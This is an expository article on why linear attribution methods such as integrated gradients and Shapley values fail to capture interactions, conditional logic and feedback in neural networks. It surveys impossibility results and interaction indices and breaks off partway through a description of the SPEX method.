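# Limits of linear attribution methods for explaining the internal causal mechanisms of neural networks

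## What a linear attribution is and what it is asked to explain

An attribution method explains a neural network's output by scoring the factors behind it, such as the words of a prompt, the pixels of an image, or parts of the network itself. A linear attribution gives each factor one score and treats the output, or its change from a reference point, as the sum of the scores. Suppose a credit model rates an applicant at 0.70 and the average applicant at 0.50. A linear attribution might split the difference into +0.30 for income, −0.15 for missed payments and +0.05 for everything else.

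Engineers use such scores to debug and audit models, and interpretability researchers now apply the same arithmetic to the internals of language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend attribution for triage, debugging and first audits, but consider it insufficient on its own for explaining the internal computation. A network does more than add up the effects of its parts. Some parts multiply the effects of others, switch them on or off, or send results back to where they came from, and a list of scores has no obvious way to represent these interactions.

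### How a network produces an output

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer, or neuron, multiplies the numbers from the layer below by fixed weights, adds up the results and puts the total through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Running an input through all the layers is called a forward pass. Without the nonlinear step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and a linear attribution would describe it exactly.

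Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. That vector is the start of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every later component adds its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions:

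middle = before + the sum of the attention heads' outputs

after = middle + MLP(middle)

Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, called the attention pattern, and brings in a weighted average of the information at those positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network of the neurons described above and works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into one number per token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

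So the final state of the stream is the sum of the starting vector and whatever each head and each MLP added. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), this structure lets researchers examine one head or MLP layer at a time. But each term in the sum depends on the state of the stream below it, so removing an early head also changes what the later components add. Inside a single head, the output is a product of attention weights and content, and the input affects both.

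### The main scoring formulas

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the general form. They treat an explanation as a second, simpler model:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if factor i is present and 0 if absent, φᵢ is the factor's score, and φ₀ is the output with every factor absent.

An image network cannot run on a missing pixel, so the user picks a baseline to represent a factor's absence. The baseline is a reference value, such as a black image, a vector of zeros, or the average over a dataset. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare this to how people assign blame by imagining the situation without the supposed cause. Given a baseline b, one can require the scores to add up to f(x) − f(b), the output's change from the baseline. The literature calls this property completeness.

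The cheapest score is gradient times input:

φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output as xᵢ changes slightly, and one backward pass through the network computes it for all inputs. The formula in effect assumes that the slope at the actual input stays the same down to zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan show how this assumption fails for the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the input gets a score of zero, although it accounts for the output's entire rise from 0 to 1.

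Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average slope is ½. Multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, as it should. The sum rule holds in general, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, computing the average takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

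Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Let v(S) be the network's output when the factors in the set S have their actual values and all others sit at the baseline. Then

φᵢ = Σ (|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

with the sum running over every set S that leaves out factor i. In words: bring the factors in one at a time in random order, note how far the output moves when factor i arrives, and average over all orders. This requires the output for every subset of factors, 2ⁿ of them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the limit for exact calculation at roughly 20 factors, beyond which people estimate by sampling.

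Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output value and distributes it backward layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons below in proportion to what each fed into that neuron. Occlusion, a still cruder method, sets one factor to its baseline, runs the network again and records the drop in the output.

### A function that a sum explains exactly

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) models an investor's capital after ten years as C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The investor puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, and ends up with $115,000.

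Gradient times input gives 1.05 × 100,000 = 105,000 for the first investment and 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 for the second. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same values because the slopes are constant. The Shapley value of the first investment is also 105,000, because adding it raises capital by that amount whether it is added first (from 0 to 105,000) or second (from 10,000 to 115,000). Occlusion gives the same 105,000 drop when the first investment is removed, and relevance propagation divides the total of 115,000 in the same proportion.

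The scores also predict what happens if the investor takes out either investment, or both. The only other thing to know about the model is its slopes, which show where the next dollar should go. It should go into the second investment, which returns ten dollars for each dollar invested, even though the first contributed over ten times as much to the total. The scores also depend on the baseline. Measured against an investor who would have put in 90,000 and 1,000 anyway, they are 10,500 and 0.

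Ancona and colleagues compared gradient times input, integrated gradients, relevance propagation, occlusion and DeepLIFT (a relative of relevance propagation that uses a baseline). They proved that the scores from these methods match the effect of removing every possible set of inputs only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task. One of their trained networks was close to linear. It was a very shallow classifier of film reviews in which each word counted the same regardless of context, and all the methods agreed on it.

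### Why people want a sum

Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A deep network with a billion weights is too complicated to serve as its own explanation, so people need a simpler model to stand in for it, and the simplest numerical one is a weighted sum. Analysts have long checked linear models by multiplying each coefficient by its input, and an auditor can take in ten of the resulting signed scores in a minute.

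Linear attribution also seems to offer a single right answer, because Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing the winnings satisfies four axioms. One is the sum rule. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any factor that never affects the output, and the symmetry axiom requires equal scores for interchangeable factors. The linearity axiom requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. This axiom constrains only the scores, so it also applies to highly nonlinear models.

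The proof shows what the scores contain. It starts with a game whose value is 1 if every member of some team T is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives non-members zero, and symmetry and the sum rule give each member an equal share of the 1. Once the baseline output is subtracted, any pattern of outputs over subsets is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines the scores in every other case. A factor's Shapley value is therefore its effect on its own plus an equal share of every joint effect in which it takes part. This seems fair for dividing money, but as a description of a machine it merges solo and joint effects into one number.

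Other researchers found counterexamples to the original claim that integrated gradients was the only method to satisfy its own axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) then established four different sets of conditions that each single the method out. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are therefore each the only method that satisfies its own set of axioms, yet they can disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns the whole output to x₁, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. Attribution methods also disagree beyond toy functions. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between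 two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### From inputs to the inside of the network

A factor can also be an internal part of the network. If we treat a layer's activations as inputs to the rest of the network, we can use the same formulas to score its neurons. Sarpong and Commey describe a version of integrated gradients called conductance, in which the scores of all the neurons in a layer add up to the output's change from the baseline. Attention heads and whole MLP layers can be factors too.

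Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each dictionary entry is called a feature, and researchers hope it stands for one concept. They name a feature by looking at what activates it. Dunefsky and colleagues found that the tokens with the strongest direct effect on one feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so they interpreted the feature as a detector of Polish surnames.

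A transcoder is a close cousin of the sparse autoencoder with a different target. Where an autoencoder reproduces a set of activations, a transcoder takes what goes into an MLP layer and approximates what comes out, again with few active features. Dunefsky and colleagues wanted this because of an obstacle in scoring one feature's effect on another across an MLP. The effect passes through a great many neurons whose slopes change with every input, so a gradient-based score holds for one input only. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one at the same position is

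(earlier feature's activation) × (its output direction · the later feature's input direction)

The second bracket is a dot product of two learned vectors, so it depends only on the weights and is the same for every prompt. In a blind test, 41 of 50 randomly drawn transcoder features were interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 from an autoencoder, so the change of target did not make the features harder to interpret.

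Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, go a step further with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features contribute to the MLP outputs of their own layer and all later layers. For each prompt, they also hold the attention patterns and the normalisation (a rescaling step in each layer) at their values from the original forward pass. These choices make the direct effects between features exactly linear, and those effects form the edges of their attribution graphs. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the method accounts for what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it.

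One can check any factor's score with an intervention, which sets an internal activation to a chosen value and runs the rest of the network to see what changes. An ablation is an intervention that removes a factor by setting it to zero, its average or some other baseline value. For the investor's capital, ablating a factor lowers the output by exactly its score, but in a network the result can depend on what else is missing. Ancona and colleagues deleted pixels from an image of a handwritten zero, once in the order ranked by occlusion and once in the order ranked by integrated gradients. The occlusion ranking had the larger effect at first, but the integrated gradients ranking overtook it after about 20 pixels. Their explanation was that many pixels in the middle of the image matter little individually but a good deal together.

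### Interaction, conditional logic and feedback

Two factors interact when their joint effect is not the sum of their separate effects, as with a safe-deposit box that needs both the customer's key and the bank's. Sarpong and Commey use the example of the product x₁x₂ with both inputs at 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients and Shapley values both assign ½ to each input, just as they would for the average of the two inputs. With a baseline of (1, 0), integrated gradients assigns everything to x₂. The attributions obey the sum rule under both baselines.

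Conditional logic is computation in which one factor determines whether or how another affects the output. Someone who cycles to work on dry days and takes the bus on wet ones will arrive late because of a bus strike only if it rains. The strike has no fixed contribution to lateness, because the weather determines which other facts matter. A well-studied example in transformers is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Given A B C … A B, it attends from the second B to C, the token after the first B, and raises the probability that C comes next. Barez and colleagues describe this as a conditional copying rule. The first B helps determine where the head attends, and C is what it copies. Separate scores for B and C would not show that C's effect depends on the first B.

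When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, the sound loops between them and grows with each pass, and it makes little sense to ask what share of the howl comes from the microphone and what share from the amplifier. Recurrent networks also have feedback, since their internal state at each step is an input to the next. A language model writing a paragraph does something similar on a larger scale, because each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. An attribution for a single token covers one pass through that loop.

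### Which factors mattered, and how the network computes

A reader may use a list of scores to learn which factors mattered for a given output or how the network computes it. Barez and colleagues distinguish these two uses, noting that input attribution indicates which parts of the input matter for a prediction but not necessarily how the model processes them.

When integrated gradients is applied to inputs, one cannot tell from the scores which of two mechanisms a network uses to compute a function. This follows from implementation invariance, one of the two axioms that Sundararajan and colleagues consider fundamental. It requires identical scores for any two networks that compute the same function, however different they are inside. This requirement is sensible if the aim is to assign credit to inputs.

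Two networks can compute the larger of two numbers in different ways, for instance, one as y + ReLU(x − y) and the other as x + ReLU(y − x). With x = 3 and y = 5, the ReLU unit in the first network outputs 0, so the answer is y. In the second network the unit outputs 2, which is added to x. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives x a score of 0 and y a score of 5 in both cases. A score for the ReLU unit would distinguish the networks on this input, which is a good reason to apply attribution to internal units. But it would still be one number for one input, and it would not show that the unit compares x and y.

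Dunefsky and colleagues make a similar point about features. Suppose an intervention on one prompt shows that a Polish-surname feature helps to activate some later feature. This doesn't show whether English surnames would work just as well, or whether there are prompts on which the Polish feature is active and the later one is inactive. They try to capture such general facts with the weight-based part of their formula.

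Matching a network's output perfectly does not establish how the network works. Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms to their substitute model so that its activations and outputs on a given prompt exactly equal the original's, but they point out that the two models may still use different mechanisms. They call agreement between the mechanisms "mechanistic faithfulness" and measure it by perturbing both models in the same way and comparing their responses.

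## Proofs about what one score per factor can say

Integrated gradients gives the same input scores to two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Networks that compute different functions can also get identical scores, as an example with two inputs shows. Let the inputs a and b each be 0 or 1, with an actual input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0). AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, OR if at least one is, and XOR if exactly one is. The formulas below extend these gates to values between 0 and 1, because the gradient methods need a slope.

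| Function | Formula | Output at (1, 1) | Shapley values and integrated gradients | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ab | 1 | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| OR | a + b − ab | 1 | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| Average | (a + b)/2 | 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| XOR | a + b − 2ab | 0 | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

Removing one input from AND takes the output to 0, removing one from OR changes nothing, and removing one from the average halves the output. Someone who had only the scores ½ and ½ would predict that the output halves in all three cases. Gradient times input separates the three functions, but it breaks the sum rule. Its scores for AND add up to 2 when the output is 1, and its scores for OR are zero although the output has risen from 0 to 1. With XOR, Shapley values and integrated gradients give both inputs zero, as they would for a function that ignored its inputs, even though flipping either input flips the output.

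### How joint effects disappear into single scores

The differences between the gates disappear because a Shapley value includes an equal share of every joint effect. Game theorists call a function's single and joint terms Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. The dividend of a group T is the output change that T produces together, minus the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it:

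d(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) v(S), summed over all subsets S of T

In these terms, the Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ d(T)/|T|, summed over all groups T that contain i

Each gate's formula gives its dividends, and each input's score is its single term plus half the joint term. AND has no single terms and a joint term of 1, so each input gets ½. In OR, either input is enough by itself, so each has a single term of 1, and a joint term of −1 corrects the double counting. Each input gets 1 − ½ = ½. The average has single terms of ½ and no joint term, so each input again gets ½. XOR has single terms of 1 and a joint term of −2, so each input gets 0.

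Integrated gradients makes the same split for a different reason. On the straight line from the baseline to (1, 1, …, 1), all inputs have the same value α. The slope of a product of k inputs with respect to any one of them is α^(k−1), which averages 1/k over the line. The two methods therefore agree on any sum of products when the baseline is zero, but they differ on functions such as the minimum.

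AND, OR and the average belong to an infinite family of functions that all get the scores ½ and ½. Each function has a joint term r, which can be any number, and two single terms of (1 − r)/2. More information is lost as the number of inputs grows. For example, ten inputs have 1,023 dividends but only ten scores.

### A switch

Conditional logic causes a worse problem. An example is the function "if c then a else b", or f = ca + (1 − c)b, with all three inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero. Since c is 1, the function returns a, and b has no effect. Shapley values and integrated gradients both assign ½ to a, ½ to b and 0 to c.

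Multiplying out the formula gives b + ca − cb. So b has a single term of 1, the pair (c, a) has a joint term of 1, and the pair (c, b) has a joint term of −1. The scores follow:

- a: ½
- b: 1 − ½ = ½
- c: ½ − ½ = 0

Here the baseline value of c is itself a setting of the switch. In every subset that leaves c out, the function reads b, and b gets its half from these subsets. Adding c makes the function read a instead of b, and because a and b are both 1, the effects of gaining a and losing b cancel.

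If b then changes to 0, the output stays at 1 because the function still ignores b, but the scores become ½ for a, ½ for c and 0 for b. Changing an ignored input has raised c's score from 0 to half of the total. When all three inputs are 1, gradient times input and occlusion do better on b, scoring b at 0 and a at 1. They also score c at 0.

### The dispute over Shapley values and logical relevance

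Marques-Silva and Huang (2024), in *Explainability is Not a Game*, argued against Shapley values using functions of this kind. They imagine a college that uses a classifier to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The classifier predicts 1 for every honours student. Among the other students, it predicts 7 for arts students from urban households, 4 for arts students from non-urban households, and 0 for everyone else. They consider an honours student in the sciences from an urban household. The prediction for this student is 1, and it would still be 1 if the student's household or field were different.

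They compute SHAP scores, which are Shapley values used to explain a machine-learning model. In their version, v(S) is the average output over all possible values of the inputs outside S. The exact scores are 0 for honours status, 1/12 for household and −1/2 for field of study. As the sum rule requires, these add up to −5/12, which is the prediction of 1 minus the average prediction of 17/12.

Honours status gets a score of zero because the rises and falls in the expected number of activities, weighted over all orders, again cancel. Learning that the student is in the honours programme lowers the expected number from 17/12 to 1 if nothing else is known, but raises it from ½ to 1 if the student is already known to be in the sciences. If the arts students outside the programme took up 2 and 3 activities instead of 4 and 7, honours status would have the largest score of the three factors, although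 nothing about honours students would have changed.

Marques-Silva and Huang use a definition of relevance from logic. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any input were removed. Honours status is sufficient by itself, so it is the only relevant input, but it is also the only input with a score of zero.

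Marques-Silva and Huang checked every non-constant Boolean function of four variables against a list of possible defects. More than 99% had at least one defect, but none had the extreme pattern of the college example. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that for every even number of variables from four up, there is a Boolean function for which a relevant input has a score of zero and an irrelevant input has a non-zero score. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the construction to a regression model with two real-valued inputs. Sampling error plays no part in these results, because the counterexamples concern exact scores, which *The Explanation Game* (2025) distinguishes from the estimates that the SHAP software produces.

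The scores are defensible if one takes their definition literally. They measure how the expected output changes as one learns the inputs, and learning that a student is in the sciences does lower the expected number of activities across the college. On this reading, −½ is correct about the average student, but few people who look up an explanation for one student's prediction are asking about the average student.

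Some of the critics have since proposed a repair that keeps Shapley's formula. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) attributes the problem to the choice of game, v(S). Shapley's proof gives a unique division for any chosen v(S), but no way to choose it. Létoffé and colleagues set v(S) to 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the same prediction (or, for a numerical output, one within a chosen tolerance) and to 0 otherwise. They prove that an input then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the college example, honours status gets 1 and the other inputs get 0. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) also treats the SHAP score as the Shapley value of one particular game, and suggests that other measures derived from Shapley values might avoid its theoretical drawbacks.

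Computing the new scores is NP-hard even for some classes of Boolean circuit whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time. Létoffé and colleagues therefore also tried a faster approximation, in which they replaced the model's output with a yes-or-no answer to whether the prediction stayed the same, and ran the standard software on that. They tested it on six decision trees with 112 possible inputs between them. The software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of those inputs when run on the original output, and for none when run on the yes-or-no answer. However, these trees were already known to cause problems for SHAP scores, and the approximation isn't guaranteed to work on others, since Boolean functions can have misleading scores too.

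Applying the repair to the switch shows that an input can be logically relevant even when the function ignores it. With all three inputs at 1, fixing c and a guarantees an output of 1. So does fixing a and b, because the function then returns 1 whichever of them it reads. All three inputs are therefore relevant, and the repaired scores are ⅔ for a and ⅙ each for b and c. This is an improvement for c, but b still scores as much as c, even though c is what makes the function ignore b on this input. Logical relevance depends only on the whole table of inputs and outputs, which does not show how a network computed its output.

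### How badly a sum predicts deletions

If scores add up, removing a set of inputs should lower the output by the sum of their scores. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts Models*, asked how closely any choice of scores could meet this requirement. Their deletion error for a set S is the gap between the real change and the predicted one:

| f(x) − f(x without S) − Σ αᵢ |, with the sum over the inputs in S

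They add up this error over every possible S.

For AND with two inputs, deleting a, b or both lowers the output by 1, so the total error is |1 − α₁| + |1 − α₂| + |1 − α₁ − α₂|. Scores of ½ and ½ give a total of 1, as do scores of 1 and 1, and no pair gives a lower total.

For an AND of d inputs, You and colleagues found that the smallest achievable total error grows roughly as e^(0.664d − 1.159). They computed a bound for each d by linear programming, so they have proved this only up to 20 inputs and conjecture that it continues. Insertion error, measured by adding inputs to an all-zero baseline, can be small for a single AND because scores of zero are wrong only for the full set. For a sum of two ANDs that share some inputs, however, the smallest total insertion error also grows exponentially. Scoring groups of inputs instead can reduce both errors to zero.

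The total error grows exponentially, but so does the number of subsets. At 20 inputs, the fitted minimum for deletion is about 184,000 across roughly a million subsets, or 0.18 per deletion for an output that is either 0 or 1. The average error per deletion shrinks slowly as d grows. The average error per insertion is tiny, since most insertions leave the output at zero.

The sum rule increases the error, though. The scores with the lowest deletion error for a large AND add up to about 2, twice the output. Shapley values must add up to 1, so they give each of the 20 inputs 1/20, and their average error is about 0.5. Deleting any single input reduces the output to 0, but the scores predict a loss of 5%.

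### Why transformers do not add up their tokens

An AND gate is an artificial example, but every attention head in a transformer also has a built-in source of interaction. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski et al., 2024) proves that a transformer cannot compute a sum of token weights, except in trivial cases where the output is constant or depends only on the first token.

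The argument uses a text that repeats one word. An additive model that gives "perfect" a weight of 1 must output 1 for "perfect", 2 for "perfect perfect" and so on. An attention head takes an average whose weights sum to 1, so averaging identical vectors gives the same result however many there are. The head passes on the same result for one "perfect" as for ten, and so does every layer above it.

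The proof leaves out positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position in a transformer. With them, a network could in principle compute the text's length and undo the averaging. Leemann and colleagues argue that networks of reasonable size could not learn to do this, and they tested unmodified models, which include positional embeddings. They generated texts averaging 15 words from a vocabulary of ten and drew the labels from a model that sums word weights. They then trained BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on this data and tested them on texts of different lengths that only repeat the word "perfect". The transformers' outputs hardly changed with length, while those of small fully connected networks followed the correct straight line fairly well. The test is extreme because long runs of one word almost never occur in such training data, but the fully connected networks were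 given the same test.

Averaging makes each token's effect depend on the other tokens. Suppose a head weights all words equally, and "good" has a value of 2 and "dull" a value of −1. Adding "dull" to "good" lowers the average from 2 to 0.5, but adding it to "good good" lowers the average only to 1. Leemann and colleagues propose giving each token two scores, a value and an importance that sets the token's weight in the average. In one film review, the word "the" had a positive value but so little importance that other words easily outweighed it.

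When they removed up to ten random words from a text, the two-score model predicted the new output with up to 70% less error than its closest competitor. On a test that only required deleting words in order of importance, ordinary Shapley values did as well on average as the two-score model. So single scores can be good enough to rank the words of a review even if they poorly predict the effect of removing those words.

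### The same score for a rising and a falling output

A single score leaves out more than interactions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove the main theorem of *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* using models that have no interactions.

They consider a user who wants to know how the output behaves as one input moves within some range around its present value. Does it rise or fall, for instance, or does it stay flat? The user sees only the scores and must choose between two such behaviours. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising one behaviour, and specificity the probability of recognising the other, each taken for the least favourable model that behaves that way. The theorem states that

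specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves 1.

The theorem covers every method that obeys the sum rule and a limited form of linearity, which requires that if the model is a sum of one-input functions, each input gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both qualify. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range in question, as a black image or a training set normally does. The class of possible models must also include functions that behave as specified inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Moderately sized ReLU networks meet this condition, but linear models do not.

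A model with a single input shows how the proof works. Let the input be 1, the baseline 0 and the range 0.8 to 1.2. The sum rule then makes the score equal f(1) − f(0). Model A outputs 1 at the baseline, falls in a straight line to 0.8 at the edge of the range, and rises from there, passing through 1 when the input is 1. Model B also starts at 1, but climbs to 1.2 at the edge of the range and then falls, also passing through 1 when the input is 1. Both models get a score of zero, so no rule based on the score can tell them apart. Setting both outputs at the baseline to −4 and redrawing the lines that lead up to the range gives both models a score of 5. The general proof does the same for one input of a larger model, changing the function's slope outside the range to give the score any desired value.

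The score is accurate in both cases, since the output at 1 equals the output at 0, but it has no bearing on how the output changes near 1. People do draw that kind of conclusion from scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021), who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio for survival.

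A worst case over all possible networks might never arise in training, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, and drew 20 test examples from each. They moved individual inputs up and down by as much as 10% of their range and recorded which direction raised the output more and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the input. Then they tried to predict both results from the scores. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and two other local methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

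Both tasks concern a narrow range around the example, which favours local methods. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the range is small enough, the plain gradient determines whether the output is sensitive to an input, while methods that obey the sum rule can still fail to do so. The experiments are therefore evidence that the scores are poorly suited to one common use. They do not test whether the scores account for the change from the baseline, which the sum rule guarantees.

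Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead testing directly whether the output depends on an input, by sampling values in the range, running the model on each and looking for a change. They prove that this test never detects an effect that isn't there, and that the chance of missing a real one shrinks exponentially with the number of runs, as long as there is a limit on how steep the model can be. The same limit would not make the attribution methods reliable. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together. For ten pixels, they calculate that detecting a 1% change in output with over 90% reliability would take about 20,000 runs. Integrated gradients needs a few hundred at most, but its score may not show whether the output depends on the input.

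### One direction where two would do

Rejected loan applicants may want to know what they could change to get a different decision, which is called recourse. They would also expect nearly identical applicants to get nearly identical advice, which is called robustness. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some continuous models no attribution method can provide both.

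The function x² is already such a model. Suppose a user wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. The user has to move left if x is below −¾ and right if x is above ¾. A score whose sign gives the correct direction is negative below −¾ and positive above ¾, so if it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between. At that point it gives the user no direction, although moving either way would work.

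Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this with a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. One rejected picture would have been accepted with a darker background. SHAP, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and two versions of LIME each gave every pixel in that picture the same score.

The result does not depend on the sum rule. It also applies to counterfactual explanations, which give the nearest input that would get a better decision. These always provide recourse, but a small change in the input can change the advice abruptly. The conflict between recourse and robustness comes from giving a single direction when several would work, so Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning the whole set of useful directions. They also show that the conflict disappears when the acceptable inputs form a convex region, as they do for a linear classifier.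 If forced to choose, they would keep recourse and give up robustness.

### What the proofs leave standing

Each proof rules out a particular inference but leaves others valid. A non-zero Shapley value shows that a factor changes the output in at least one combination of present and absent factors, because the dummy axiom would otherwise make it zero. But a factor with a Shapley value of zero can also change the output, as XOR and the switch show. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) makes explicit that Shapley values use the model's outputs only at combinations of present and absent factors, so they carry no information about the outputs at intermediate factor values.

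The dividends also show when Shapley values can be added up to predict the effect of removing a set of factors. The error of that prediction can never exceed the combined size of the joint terms. Where those terms are small, as in the film-review classifier of Ancona and colleagues, the scores predict the effects of deletions well. The size of the terms has to be measured for each model and input. Researchers can estimate some of them with interaction indices, which score pairs and larger groups.

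The theorems are about functions, so they apply to internal factors as much as to words and pixels. Researchers have found AND-like and OR-like combinations among the components of language models. One way to avoid the theorems' limits is to restrict the class of models. Ameisen and colleagues do this by holding the attention patterns and normalisation fixed, which makes sums over the direct effects between features correct. But if the attention pattern selected a over b, they have also fixed the switch, and c gets no score.

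## Scores for groups of factors, and rules in place of scores

A single score for each factor merges its separate and joint effects. One solution is to report joint effects separately by also scoring pairs and larger groups of factors. Another is to replace the scores with conditions that guarantee the output.

### Scores for pairs

Two factors interact if the presence of one changes the effect of the other. With the factors in a set T already present, the size of that change for factors i and j is

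Δᵢⱼ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

where v(S) is again the output when only the factors in S have their actual values. The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of Δᵢⱼ(T) over every set T that leaves out both factors. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, give the general definition for groups of any size. In terms of Harsanyi dividends, the score of a group S is

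I(S) = Σ d(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1), summed over all groups T that contain S

For a single factor, this is the ordinary Shapley value. With only two inputs, the pair's score is simply its joint term, and the gates finally come apart:

| Function | Shapley values of a and b | Interaction index of the pair | Shapley-Taylor scores of a, b and the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ½, ½ | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| OR | ½, ½ | −1 | 1, 1, −1 |
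| Average | ½, ½ | 0 | ½, ½, 0 |
| XOR | 0, 0 | −2 | 1, 1, −2 |

A positive pair score means that the inputs add more together than separately, and a negative one means that they overlap or cancel.

Adding the interaction index to the Shapley values breaks the sum rule. For AND, ½ + ½ + 1 makes 2, although the output is 1, because the Shapley values already include the joint effect. The Shapley-Taylor index in the last column avoids the double counting. The user chooses a maximum group size k. Groups smaller than k get only their own dividend, and each group S of size k gets an equal share of the dividend of every group that contains it:

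I(S) = Σ d(T) / C(|T|, k), summed over all groups T that contain S

where C(|T|, k) is the number of groups of size k inside T.

Pair scores also recover the switch, "if c then a else b". With all three inputs at 1, c had a Shapley value of zero, but the Shapley-Taylor index with k = 2 gives 1 to b, 1 to the pair (c, a), −1 to the pair (c, b) and 0 to everything else. These scores show that b determines the output when c is 0, and that changing c to 1 removes b's contribution and adds a's.

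Scores for pairs of inputs have the same ambiguity, however. An AND of three inputs and the average of the three possible pairwise ANDs both get ⅓ for each pair and 0 for each single input. Yet deleting one input reduces the first function to 0 and the second only to ⅓. Scoring triples distinguishes these two functions, but not an AND of four inputs from the average of the four possible three-way ANDs.

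Each level also takes more computation. A set of n factors has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ groups in all. A prompt of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and roughly 10³⁰¹ groups.

### Searching for the few large interactions

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) say in *SPEX* that earlier interaction methods can handle at most about 20 inputs. Their method can handle around a thousand if only a few of the possible groups of inputs have a sizeable effect.

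SPEX hides some of the words in a prompt and records how the output changes. For a classifier, the output is a logit. For generated text, it is a measure of how probable the model still finds its original answer. SPEX then describes these outputs with a different set of terms from the dividends:

f(m) = Σ F(k) × (−1)^(number of words in group k that are visible under mask m), summed over all groups k

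Each term changes sign whenever one of the group's words appears or disappears. In this form, XOR needs only a constant of ½ and a pair coefficient of −½, while AND needs four coefficients of size ¼. Kang and colleagues chose this form because small errors in the outputs stay small in the coefficients F(k) but can grow in the dividends, which are easy to calculate afterwards.

The search has four steps:

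1. Run the model on masks with a structure that makes it possible to sort all the coefficients into 256 bins and calculate each bin's total. Do this for three different sortings. If few coefficients are large, many bins will contain only one of them.
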